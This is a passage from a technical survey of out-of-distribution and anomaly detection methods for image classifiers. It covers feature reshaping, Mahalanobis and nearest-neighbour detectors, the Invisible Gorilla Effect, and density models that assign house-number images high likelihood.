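On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, ODIN had an average FPR@95 of 35.7%, close to the energy score's 33.0%. ODIN needs values for $T$ and $\varepsilon$ and the extra passes through the network. The energy score can also use a temperature, but Liu and colleagues left it at 1 because they found that raising it made the score less useful.

Other detectors use gradients with respect to the weights. GradNorm compares the softmax output with an even split, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and sums the absolute values of the divergence's gradient. For the weights of the final layer this works out as

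$$S_{\text{GradNorm}} = \sum_k |h_k| \cdot \sum_c \left| p_c - \tfrac{1}{K} \right|$$

so the score is the total size of the features times the distance of the prediction from an even split. When the softmax is near certainty, the second factor is almost at its maximum and the score mostly measures the size of the features. In Hassan and colleagues' ImageNet tests, GradNorm beat energy on ResNet-50, with an FPR@95 of 40.7% against 59.1%. On ConvNeXt-B its AUROC was 0.396, worse than chance.

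### Reshaping the features before scoring

The logits are weighted sums of the features, so a few very large features can produce large logits. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) looked at the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On familiar images, the features all had roughly the same average value. On photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, the averages varied much more, and some were far above the rest.

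ReAct therefore caps the features, replacing each $h_k$ with $\min(h_k, c)$, where $c$ is the 90th percentile of the features on familiar images. It then computes the logits and the energy score from the capped features. This reduced the average FPR@95 on four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. With the cap at the 65th percentile, the FPR@95 was 74.6%, worse than with no cap. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise. Capping reduced classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by taking the label from the original features. On CIFAR-10, the FPR@95 fell only slightly, from 35.6% to 32.9%.

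Three later methods change the features or weights in other ways. DICE keeps only the weights of the final layer that contribute most to the logits, where a contribution is a weight times a feature, and sets the others to zero. ASH sets an image's smaller features to zero. Its simplest version, ASH-P, stops there, ASH-B gives all the remaining features one common value, and ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where

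$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all features}}{\text{sum of the largest features}}$$

*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) introduced SCALE, which multiplies all the features by the same factor, $e^r$, and removes none. This leaves the order of the logits unchanged, apart from the effect of the constants $b_c$, so the predicted class normally stays the same.

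The following invented example has two images with four features each. Each image's features add up to 10, but the first set has a peak. ReAct caps each feature at 3, and for the other methods, "the largest" means the two largest features.

| Method | Peaked features (6, 2, 1, 1) | Even features (3, 3, 2, 2) | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | (3, 2, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 2, 2) | 7 and 10 |
| ASH-P | (6, 2, 0, 0) | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 8 and 6 |
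| ASH-S | (20.9, 7.0, 0, 0) | (15.9, 15.9, 0, 0) | 27.9 and 31.8 |
| SCALE | (20.9, 7.0, 3.5, 3.5) | (15.9, 15.9, 10.6, 10.6) | 34.9 and 52.9 |

If a larger total means larger logits, ReAct and SCALE lower the score of the image with peaked features relative to the one with even features, and simple pruning raises it. Which method helps should then depend on whether unfamiliar images have more peaked features than familiar ones.

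The theory behind SCALE requires the features' mean, divided by their standard deviation, to be higher on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this was true in only one of the four main test set-ups of OpenOOD, a standard collection of OOD tests. SCALE still had a higher AUROC than plain energy in three of them, so the theory can't fully explain why it works. In the fourth, CIFAR-10, SCALE reduced the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.852, and ReAct, DICE and all versions of ASH also did worse than plain energy.

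Scaling has another problem in networks without a ReLU before the final layer, such as ConvNeXt and most transformers, because their features can be negative. For features of (3, 1, −2, −3), the sum of all four is −1 and the sum of the two largest is 4, so $r$ is −0.25. SCALE then multiplies the features by 0.78, which shrinks them when it was supposed to enlarge them.

Guglielmo and Masana propose replacing each image's feature values with a fixed set. They compute this set by sorting each training image's features by size and averaging the sorted lists. In a new image, the largest feature takes the largest average value, the second largest takes the second, and so on. All images then have the same set of values, whether their original features were peaked or even, so only the order of the features can affect the score. With ConvNeXt-B, this raised the AUROC of the energy score from 0.594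 to 0.849 without any tuning. But with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the method reached 0.866, compared with 0.904 for SCALE.

### Does batch normalisation cause the peaks?

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which uses constants computed from the training images, is "one plausible explanation" for the abnormal features. To test this, they recomputed the constants from a batch of OOD images. The peaks disappeared, and on iNaturalist the AUROC of the energy score rose from 0.900 to 0.996, compared with 0.962 for ReAct.

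The test shows that the constants affect the features, but it overstates how much they explain. The network used one set of constants for familiar images and another for unfamiliar ones, and that difference may have made the images easier to separate. A detector couldn't choose constants this way in practice because it would need to know in advance which images are unfamiliar.

Batch normalisation is not necessary for features to be irregular on OOD images, though it may strengthen the effect. Sun and colleagues found similarly irregular features in a network with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately, and in one with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights instead of the features. ReAct reduced the average FPR@95 from 66.3% to 51.6% for the first network and from 50.3% to 26.8% for the second. Sun and colleagues' mathematical analysis doesn't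 establish the cause, because it assumes that features on unfamiliar images are more variable and skewed towards high values. It only derives from this that a cap lowers them more than features on familiar images.

### Using what pooling discards

Two methods from 2026 use the feature maps from before global average pooling, which dilutes strong responses confined to a small area. If a map with 49 positions is zero except for a value of $v$ at one of them, its average is only $0.02v$, but its standard deviation is $0.14v$ and its maximum is $v$.

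DAVIS replaces each feature with the maximum of its map, or with the map's mean plus $\kappa$ standard deviations, $\mu_k + \kappa\sigma_k$. The original final layer then turns the new features into logits, which can be used to compute energy or another score. To choose $\kappa$, Hassan and colleagues added noise to familiar images and treated the results as OOD. This gave values of 3.0 for CIFAR networks, 0.5 for older ImageNet networks such as ResNet-50, and 2.0 for newer ones.

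On ImageNet, they used five far-OOD datasets: iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, two collections of scenes and one of textures. Adding the standard deviation to SCALE lowered the FPR@95 of ResNet-50 from 24.8% to 22.8%. They describe this drop of two percentage points as a reduction of about 8%, which is the relative change. The gain was larger for ConvNeXt-B with a detector that compares features with those of training images, where the FPR@95 fell from 67.2% to 39.4%. Using the maximum instead of the standard deviation made that detector worse, raising its FPR@95 to 80.7%. On three near-OOD datasets, the better DAVIS variant for ResNet-50 still accepted 75.8% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 78.0% for ASH-S.

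The same group's second method, which Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Catalyst*, leaves the features alone and multiplies an existing score by a factor computed from the feature maps:

$$S^{*}(x) = S(x) \sum_k \min(f_k(x), c)$$

Here $f_k$ is the mean, standard deviation or maximum of map $k$, and $c$ is a cap like ReAct's. The label comes from the unaltered network, so accuracy doesn't change. The multiplication makes sense only when $S(x)$ is positive, because a larger factor would lower a negative score, and energy scores can be negative.

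On four ImageNet OOD datasets, ResNet-50 had an FPR@95 of 17.0% with Catalyst and ReAct combined, and 21.9% with SCALE, the best existing method tested. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with six OOD datasets, FPR@95 fell from 19.7% to 13.2%. The gains over SCALE were marginal when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which closely resembles CIFAR-10.

Hassan and colleagues attribute the improvement to information that pooling discards. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the maximum worked better than the mean (13.2% against 19.9%). But the ImageNet figure of 17.0% used the mean, which pooling keeps, and the standard deviation and maximum did slightly worse. The gain for ResNet-50 must therefore come from using the total size of the features a second time, much as GradNorm does.

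The choice of test also affects these comparisons. Hassan and colleagues avoided OpenOOD because it omits some difficult scenes and textures and uses OOD images to tune the detectors. In their test of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SCALE reduced the FPR@95 of plain energy from 35.5% to 21.1%. In Guglielmo and Masana's OpenOOD test, which also includes near-OOD images, SCALE raised the same architecture's FPR@95 from 48.2% to 71.8%.

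### Confidence far from the training data

All these methods are meant to correct scores that are too high on unfamiliar images. A theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf is a common explanation for such scores. It applies to networks made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations and average or max pooling. In each linear region $r$ of such a network, the logits are $V^r x + a^r$, where $V^r$ is a matrix with one row per class.

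The theorem requires that no $V^r$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$p_k(\alpha x) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The regions are convex, so the ray from the origin through $x$ can't re-enter a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the scaled input eventually stays in one. There, each logit changes at a constant rate, $v_c^{\top} x$, where $v_c$ is the row for class $c$. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, which happens only for a negligible set of inputs, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit.

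Hein and colleagues conclude that methods using only the classifier's output can't recognise these inputs as OOD. This is true of the softmax probability, even with a temperature, because the gaps between the logits still grow without limit. It doesn't follow for the energy score, which also depends on the level of the logits, because the theorem covers only the gaps. If all the logits fall but one falls more slowly than the rest, the softmax probability tends to 1 while the energy score tends to minus infinity, so energy can still detect the input. If the largest logit rises, energy fails as well.

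Capping the features, as ReAct does, violates a condition of the theorem. Far enough along the ray, every feature is constant, either at the cap or below it. The logits then stop changing, so all rows of $V^r$ are zero and therefore identical. The confidence levels off below 1, but it may still be high.

It is unclear how much the theorem explains about photographs, because pixel values are bounded and a photograph of a fox is no brighter than one of a cat. Hein and colleagues also ran their scaling experiment with noise on a second CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to give every class equal confidence on noise. This network also uses ReLU, and scaled noise could still push it to 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, only 3.4% of the images kept a confidence above 95% on this network,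 compared with 99.9% of the images on the ordinary network.

The two networks also differed on photographs of house numbers, where the average confidence was 0.800 for the ordinary network and 0.263 for the other. On CIFAR-100 images, it was 0.764 for both. The theorem applies to both networks, so it can't explain the difference on house numbers. It shows that no training method can make an ordinary ReLU network unconfident everywhere, but the network's confidence on actual photographs depends on its training.

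## Detecting unfamiliar images from internal features

A classifier's final layer discards most of what the features contain. In a ResNet-18 that separates cats from dogs, this layer turns 512 features into two logits, so the features can change in at least 510 independent directions without affecting either logit. If an airplane's features differ from those of cats and dogs only along these directions, every score computed from the logits alone will miss it. Feature-based detectors instead compare an image's features with those of the training images.

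### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. The first step is to average the features of each class's training images, which gives a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$. The second is to estimate how the features vary around these means:

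$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of training image $i$, $y_i$ is its class and $N$ is the number of training images. The matrix $\Sigma$ is called the covariance, and all classes share it. With 512 features it has over 130,000 distinct entries, far too many to estimate separately for each class of CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. The score of a new image is minus the squared distance to the nearest class:

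$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a network had only two features, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then $d_1^2/9 + d_2^2/0.25$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the shifts from the class mean. A shift of 3 along the first axis gives a squared distance of 1, and a shift of 1 along the second gives 4. The first shift is larger in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is smaller because training images often vary that much along the first axis.

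Lee and colleagues justify the method with a result from statistics. If the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and all classes share a covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. However, multiplying every class's density by the same function of the features preserves the softmax form, so the softmax shows how features divide between the classes but not how common they are overall, which is the information a detector needs. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning images to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as the softmax, but this too tests only the division between classes.

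They added two refinements. One changes each pixel slightly to bring the image's features closer to the nearest class, much as ODIN does for the softmax probability. The other combines distances from several layers. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, FPR@95 was 67.5% for the softmax baseline, 45.5% for the plain distance and 3.6% with both refinements. Either refinement alone brought the rate below 9%, so these additions account for much of the method's original success.

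### Relative distances and normalised features

The plain distance is weaker on near-OOD images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that its average AUROC for ResNet-18 networks on OpenOOD's near-OOD tests was 0.688, and that adjusting the covariance raised this to 0.798.

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced the weakness to directions in which the features vary less. When the axes are rotated so that the features vary independently, the squared distance is a sum of terms $d_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $d_k$ is the distance from the class mean along axis $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along that axis. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images lay further from the class means than familiar images did along the 120 axes with the largest variances.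 The two groups looked alike along the remaining axes, which still made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference.

To correct for this, they fit one more Gaussian to all the training images together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance to it from the squared distance to each class. In the two-dimensional case, suppose the class means differ only along the first axis, so the variance over all classes is 36 along that axis and still 0.25 along the second. For a class located at the overall mean, a shift of 3 along the first axis now counts as 1 − 9/36 = 0.75, and a shift of 1 along the second counts as 4 − 4 = 0. The relative distance ignores any direction in which the classes don't differ. This helps when those directions contain only noise, but it misses images that are unusual only in those directions.

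The relative distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 0.749 to 0.810, compared with 0.801 for the softmax baseline. Like the remedy that Le Lan and Dinh discuss, it is equivalent to a ratio of two densities, and it uses the whole training set as the background. It does not help every network. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports an FPR@95 of 62.5% for the relative distance and 49.5% for the plain one on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested with five OpenOOD datasets.

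Müller and Hein identified a different problem, which is that feature vectors vary in length. If the features of a class were Gaussian, their vectors would have nearly the same length in hundreds of dimensions. In SwinV2-B, a transformer, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes, and images with short feature vectors received high scores whether or not they were familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors because they activate few filters, which explains why the detector can miss images that look nothing like a photograph.

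Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, $h/\lVert h\rVert$, before computing the means, the covariance and the score. With a ConvNeXtV2, the plain distance accepted at least 10% of the images in 5 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images at the usual threshold, while the normalised distance stayed below 10% on all 17. Across 44 ImageNet models, normalisation lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%.

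The effect of normalisation depended heavily on how the network had been trained. On the ResNet-50 mentioned above, it raised the FPR@95 from 49.5% to 52.0%. On another ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together, it lowered the FPR@95 from 95.5% to 44.5%. Normalisation also discards the overall size of the features, which GradNorm and Catalyst use as a sign of familiarity. A newer variant, *MahaVar* (2026), uses both the Mahalanobis distance and how much that distance varies between classes, since a familiar image should lie much closer to one class than to the others.

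### Distance to the nearest training images

A mean and a covariance describe a class poorly if its features form several clusters. Suppose half of the cat images lie near −3 on the first axis and the other half near 3, perhaps because some show the face and others the whole body. The mean is 0 and the variance is 9, as before. An unfamiliar image at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though every cat image in the training set is about 3 away from it.

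*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this by comparing the new image with the training images. The method scales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the Euclidean distance from the new image's vector to that of every training image. The score is minus the $k$-th smallest distance. With $k = 1$, a single odd or mislabelled training image could make an unfamiliar image look familiar, whereas a larger $k$ requires several training images to be close. Because all the vectors have length 1, the ranking depends only on the angles between them.

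The nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, but it needs much more memory. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and over a million ImageNet training images, the stored vectors take up more than 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The class means and shared covariance used by the Mahalanobis distance take up about 25 megabytes. In Müller and Hein's tests, nearest neighbours had an average FPR@95 of 48.9% across the 44 models, worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, they did a little better than the plain distance (76.6% against 79.5%) but worse than the normalised one (72.9%).

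### Gram matrices and ViM

Pooled features show how strongly each filter responded, but not whether two filters responded in the same place. A Gram matrix records this. For feature maps $k$ and $l$, its entry is the sum of their products over all positions:

$$G_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j)\,f_l(i,j)$$

Suppose one map responds to stripes and another to fur, and each has four positions. For an image of a striped cat, both maps might be (1, 1, 0, 0). For an image of a plain cat beside a smooth striped cushion, the stripe map might be (1, 1, 0, 0) and the fur map (0, 0, 1, 1). Each map averages 0.5 in both images, so average pooling can't distinguish them. The Gram entry for stripes and fur is 2 for the first image and 0 for the second.

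A detector by Sastry and Oore computes Gram matrices at many layers, including some from feature maps raised to higher powers, which gives strong responses more weight. For each class, it stores the smallest and largest values from the training images. It then adds up how far a new image's values fall outside the ranges for its predicted class. A large total means the image is probably unfamiliar. The detector can miss an image in which every value is within its range but the combination is unusual.

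ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It first finds the directions along which the training features vary most and removes them from the new image's features. The length of what remains, the residual, measures how far the image departs from the usual patterns of variation. ViM multiplies this length by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that on training images the result is on average as large as the largest logit, and adds it to the softmax as the logit of an invented extra class. The more probable this class is, the more unfamiliar the image. Ranking images this way is equivalent to using the score

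$$S_{\text{ViM}} = S_{\text{energy}} - \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{res}}\rVert$$

where $h_{\text{res}}$ is the residual. An image with logits of (10, 2, 1) has an energy score of about 10. If its extra logit is 4, the invented class gets a probability of 0.2%. If the extra logit is 12, the probability is 88%, even though the classifier itself is nearly certain of its label.

In the two-dimensional case, ViM would treat the first axis as usual variation and the second as residual. A shift of 3 along the first axis would add nothing to the residual, so ViM could detect it only through the logits. Across Müller and Hein's 44 models, ViM had an average FPR@95 of 41.9%, almost the same as that of the plain Mahalanobis distance.

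### What pooling and the choice of layer preserve

All these detectors can only use differences that remain in the features they receive. Li and colleagues examined this limit with an oracle test of feature overlap. Average pooling discards the position of each response and dilutes the effect of anything small, such as a pen mark or the scratch on a machine part.

Detection also depends on which layer the features come from. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, while later layers respond more to what distinguishes the classes, so ink or noise may be easier to detect in an early layer and a new kind of object in a late one. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance at different depths of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and found that earlier layers often detected images from other datasets better than the final features did. They combined the layers by training a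 small classifier on validation images to set each layer's weight.

No single layer is best for detecting every kind of unfamiliar image. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one artefact with the Mahalanobis distance was the worst for another. A user who doesn't know which kind of artefact will appear therefore can't choose the best layer in advance.

Some methods keep the features at each position separate instead of pooling them. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) does this with a network that labels every part of an image. It scores each position by the average distance from its features to their $k$ nearest neighbours in a reference library. Industrial inspection systems also use patch-level features. In scans of tissue slides, the tissue relevant to a diagnosis often fills only a small part of the image, so Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026),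 in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, average only the ten patches that best match each class. This stops irrelevant tissue from dominating the score, but it could also exclude an unfamiliar patch.

### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

Anthony and colleagues found that many detectors are better at detecting unfamiliar objects that resemble the region the classifier relies on, even though resemblance to the training images would be expected to make detection harder. They named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

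Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks, using ResNet-18, VGG16 and the transformer ViT-B/32. The methods included 17 feature-based and 13 confidence-based detectors for trained classifiers, and ten that required special training or a separate model. "Confidence-based" here means that the score uses the network's output or the layer just before it, so the group includes ViM. The benchmarks used chest X-rays, photographs of skin, and images of pills and metal nuts. The team labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact.

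In the skin photographs, the region of interest was the lesion, which is reddish brown on average. The experiments compared red ink with green, purple and black ink, and red, orange and yellow colour charts with green, blue, black and grey ones. The table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors on a ResNet-18.

| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Charts similar to lesions | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
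| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Gram matrices | 0.803 | 0.727 | 0.591 | 0.568 |
| ViM | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.652 | 0.640 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |

The reported AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher on red ink than on black ink. When the colour was dissimilar, the AUROC averaged over the ink and chart benchmarks fell by 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. A smaller drop does not make a detector better overall. The softmax baseline beat the Mahalanobis distance on dissimilar ink, but on dissimilar charts it was barely better than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect. Failing to detect dissimilar ink matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and 9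 points on those with black ink.

Anthony and colleagues tested whether colour explained the differences between photographs with red and black artefacts by recolouring the charts while keeping their texture. Turning lesion-coloured charts black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.938, and giving the other charts the average lesion colour raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. For nearest neighbours, both changes lowered the AUROC, the first from 0.913 to 0.859 and the second from 0.906 to 0.890. Recolouring may therefore have side effects, though charts recoloured to match lesions were still easier to detect than charts recoloured black.

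The X-ray experiment is more direct because it changed the region of interest instead of the artefact. The classifiers detected enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the artefacts were small squares covering 1% of the image. Changing the squares from bright to dark lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by 6.3% on average. Anthony and colleagues then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. These classifiers made dark squares easier to detect than bright ones, and changing the squares from dark to bright lowered the AUROC by 4.3%.

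The effect seems real, but its size is uncertain. The red-ink results come from 22 photographs. Repeating the experiment with 25 random seeds shows how much the results vary between trained networks, but not how much they would vary with other photographs. The differences were much smaller on the colour charts, which have hundreds of images in each group. The comparison on metal nuts uses eight images of each ink colour. The two inks were also almost equally far from the colour of the nuts (40.9 and 45.1 in RGB units), and Anthony and colleagues call blue the similar ink in one place and black in another. The large gaps they report for metal nuts are therefore weak evidence that similarity to the object is the cause.

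They also chose the best configuration separately for each artefact, using the OOD images. A user could not do this in advance, so performance in practice would probably be lower. Whether the effect appears can also depend on this choice. With the Mahalanobis distance, red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink at most layers of the ResNet-18, but at some layers it was no easier.

### Why detectors may discount a change of colour

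Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes move the features along directions in which the training images already vary a lot. In the two-dimensional case, black ink might shift the features by 3 along the first axis and red ink by 1 along the second. Black ink changes the features more, but its squared distance is 1, compared with 4 for red ink. Nearest-neighbour methods don't divide by the variance, but a similar problem can arise because an image shifted along a widely spread axis may still be close to some training images.

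To test this, they measured how well each direction in the features separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours. Higher-variance directions tended to separate them better (rank correlation 0.47). They then removed the five directions that separated the colours best. They had identified these from the colour charts, so the ink results also test whether the directions apply to another artefact.

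Removing five directions raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on dissimilar ink from 0.636 to 0.758 but barely changed it on red ink, from 0.770 to 0.775, which closed most of the gap between the two. On the charts, dissimilar colours became easier to detect than similar ones, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.958. Removing ten directions reduced the AUROC on red ink to 0.537, apparently because those directions also contained useful information. XOOD-M, another feature-based detector, got worse on both kinds of ink even with five directions removed.

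Discounting alone can't explain the improvement. If black ink moved the features only along the first axis, removing that axis would reduce its squared distance from 1 to 0 and make it harder to detect. Removing axes helps only if the ink also moves the features along the remaining ones and the removed axes obscured that movement. For example, suppose an ordinary photograph has shifts of 3 and 0.5 along the first and second axes, giving a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2, while an inked photograph has shifts of 0 and 0.6, giving 0 + 1.44 = 1.44. The inked photograph looks more familiar. Removing the first axis leaves 1 for the ordinary photograph and 1.44 for the inked one, so the inked photograph then looks less familiar. The experiment still supports the view that high-variance directions are involved.

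Finding the directions also requires examples of artefacts in known colours. Anthony and colleagues tried randomly varying the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images instead, which needs no such examples. Mild variation raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.856 on red ink and 0.709 on the other colours, although the gap between the two widened slightly. Classification accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

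## Detecting anomalies with a separate model of normal images

The detectors described so far depend on a classifier trained on labelled classes. A factory may have thousands of photographs of good metal parts, a handful of defective ones and no classes to tell apart. Ruff and colleagues point out that even labelled anomalies, where they exist, are usually too few to cover every way something can be abnormal. The usual approach is therefore to train a model on normal images alone and flag whatever deviates from it. Such a model can map normal images close to one point, reconstruct them, store pieces of them or estimate their density.

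### Mapping normal images close to one point

Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, trains a convolutional network $\phi$ with weights $W$ to place normal images near a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_W\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi_W(x_i) - c\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \lVert W_\ell\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images. The second term, summed over the layers $\ell$, keeps the weights small. The detection score is the negative squared distance to the centre, $-\lVert \phi_W(x)-c\rVert^2$.

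A network that outputs $c$ for every input makes the first term zero, but it then gives normal and abnormal images the same score. This is called collapse. If a layer had learned constants, training could cause collapse by setting the layer's weights to zero and its constants to $c$, so Deep SVDD has no learned constants in any layer, including the $\beta$ of batch normalisation. Setting all weights to zero then makes the output zero, so $c$ must not be zero. In practice, $c$ is the average output of the untrained network on the training images. It stays fixed, since training could otherwise move both $c$ and the outputs to zero. The activation function must also be unbounded, like ReLU, because a bounded function such as the sigmoid levels off near 1, and a hidden unit stuck near 1 works like a learned constant.

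These constraints prevent exact collapse, but training still pushes the network to ignore whatever varies among normal images. Suppose a network computes $w_1 a + w_2 b$ from two measurements, $a$ and $b$, and the centre is 1. In normal images $a$ is always 1, while $b$ varies between −1 and 1 and averages zero. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, the best solution is $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. An image with $a = 3$ lies at a distance of 2 from the centre and is easy to flag. An image with $a = 1$ and $b = 10$ lies at the centre, so the network misses it, even though no normal image has a $b$ above 1. A nearest-neighbour detector using the same two measurements would flag it.

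### Reconstructing the image

A convolutional autoencoder has an encoder, which shrinks an image to a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training on normal images minimises the difference between each image $x$ and its reconstruction $r(x)$, and the detection score is $-\lVert x - r(x)\rVert^2$. Researchers hope the autoencoder will rebuild anomalies badly because it was not trained on them.

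An autoencoder that reconstructs normal images perfectly can also reconstruct some anomalies perfectly. Suppose every normal image has two equal, dark pixels, with values between 0 and 0.3. An autoencoder can store their average as its code and copy it to both pixels, which reconstructs every normal image perfectly. An image with pixels (1, 0) comes back as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. But an all-white image, (1, 1), comes back unchanged, because averaging and copying also works for equal pixels outside the training range. Real autoencoders learn to reconstruct edges and smooth surfaces, and many anomalies consist of these too.

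The code must be small enough to keep the autoencoder from copying anomalies, but large enough to avoid blurring normal images. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, note that reconstruction methods used to need careful calibration of this bottleneck. Blur matters because the error adds up over the whole image. In a greyscale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a scratch that causes an error of 0.5 at 50 pixels adds 12.5 to the total squared error, while a harmless error of 0.02 at every pixel adds 20.

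### Storing patches of normal images

PatchCore, which Roth and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares small regions instead of whole images. It passes the normal photographs through a network already trained on ImageNet, takes features from the middle layers, and averages each position with its neighbours. On a grid of 28 by 28 positions, 200 photographs give 156,800 feature vectors. PatchCore stores a small share, perhaps 1%, by repeatedly adding the vector furthest from those already chosen. The stored vectors therefore still cover rare but normal patches.

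For a new image, PatchCore measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored one, and the largest of these distances essentially determines the score. A scratch in a single position can therefore get an image flagged, whereas average pooling would have diluted it. A harmless patch can also get an image flagged if the memory contains nothing similar. The method needs no labels from the factory, but it relies on features learned from ImageNet labels.

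The standard test is MVTec AD, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, with only defect-free images for training. Roth and colleagues reported an AUROC above 0.99 for separating defective from good images, which leaves little room to compare newer methods. A harder successor, MVTec LOCO AD, adds logical anomalies, such as two pushpins in a compartment meant for one. Each pin looks normal by itself, so a memory of patches may contain a close match for every part of the image. Another harder successor, MVTec AD 2, was released in 2025 and includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. In the paper introducing it, leading methods averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how well a heatmap covers each defect while marking few normal pixels. This figure is not directly comparable with the AUROC above, because locating a defect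 is harder than detecting that an image contains one.

### Why models of density prefer house numbers

A model that estimates the density of normal images could detect anomalies directly, as images to which it assigns low density. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the pixels' probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. A normalising flow such as Glow uses a series of invertible steps to turn the image into numbers that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution, then computes the density with the change-of-variables formula. A variational autoencoder (VAE) approximates the density.

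Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained all three kinds on CIFAR-10 and found that each gave photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset a higher density than CIFAR-10's own images. They report density in bits per dimension, which is minus its base-2 logarithm divided by the number of values in the image, here 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so a lower figure means a higher density. Glow gave the CIFAR-10 test images an average of 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 values, this gap is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had around $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical test photograph. Images of a single colour had an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

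The effect did not depend on when training stopped, and averaging five Glow models left it almost unchanged. It did not occur in reverse, as a Glow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less. Under a bell curve, data with the same mean but less spread fall nearer the peak and get a higher average density than the data the curve was fitted to. As expected from this explanation, moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood. The derivation uses a rough approximation, and the calculation for house numbers covers only flows that stretch every image by the same amount, which the standard Glow does not do.

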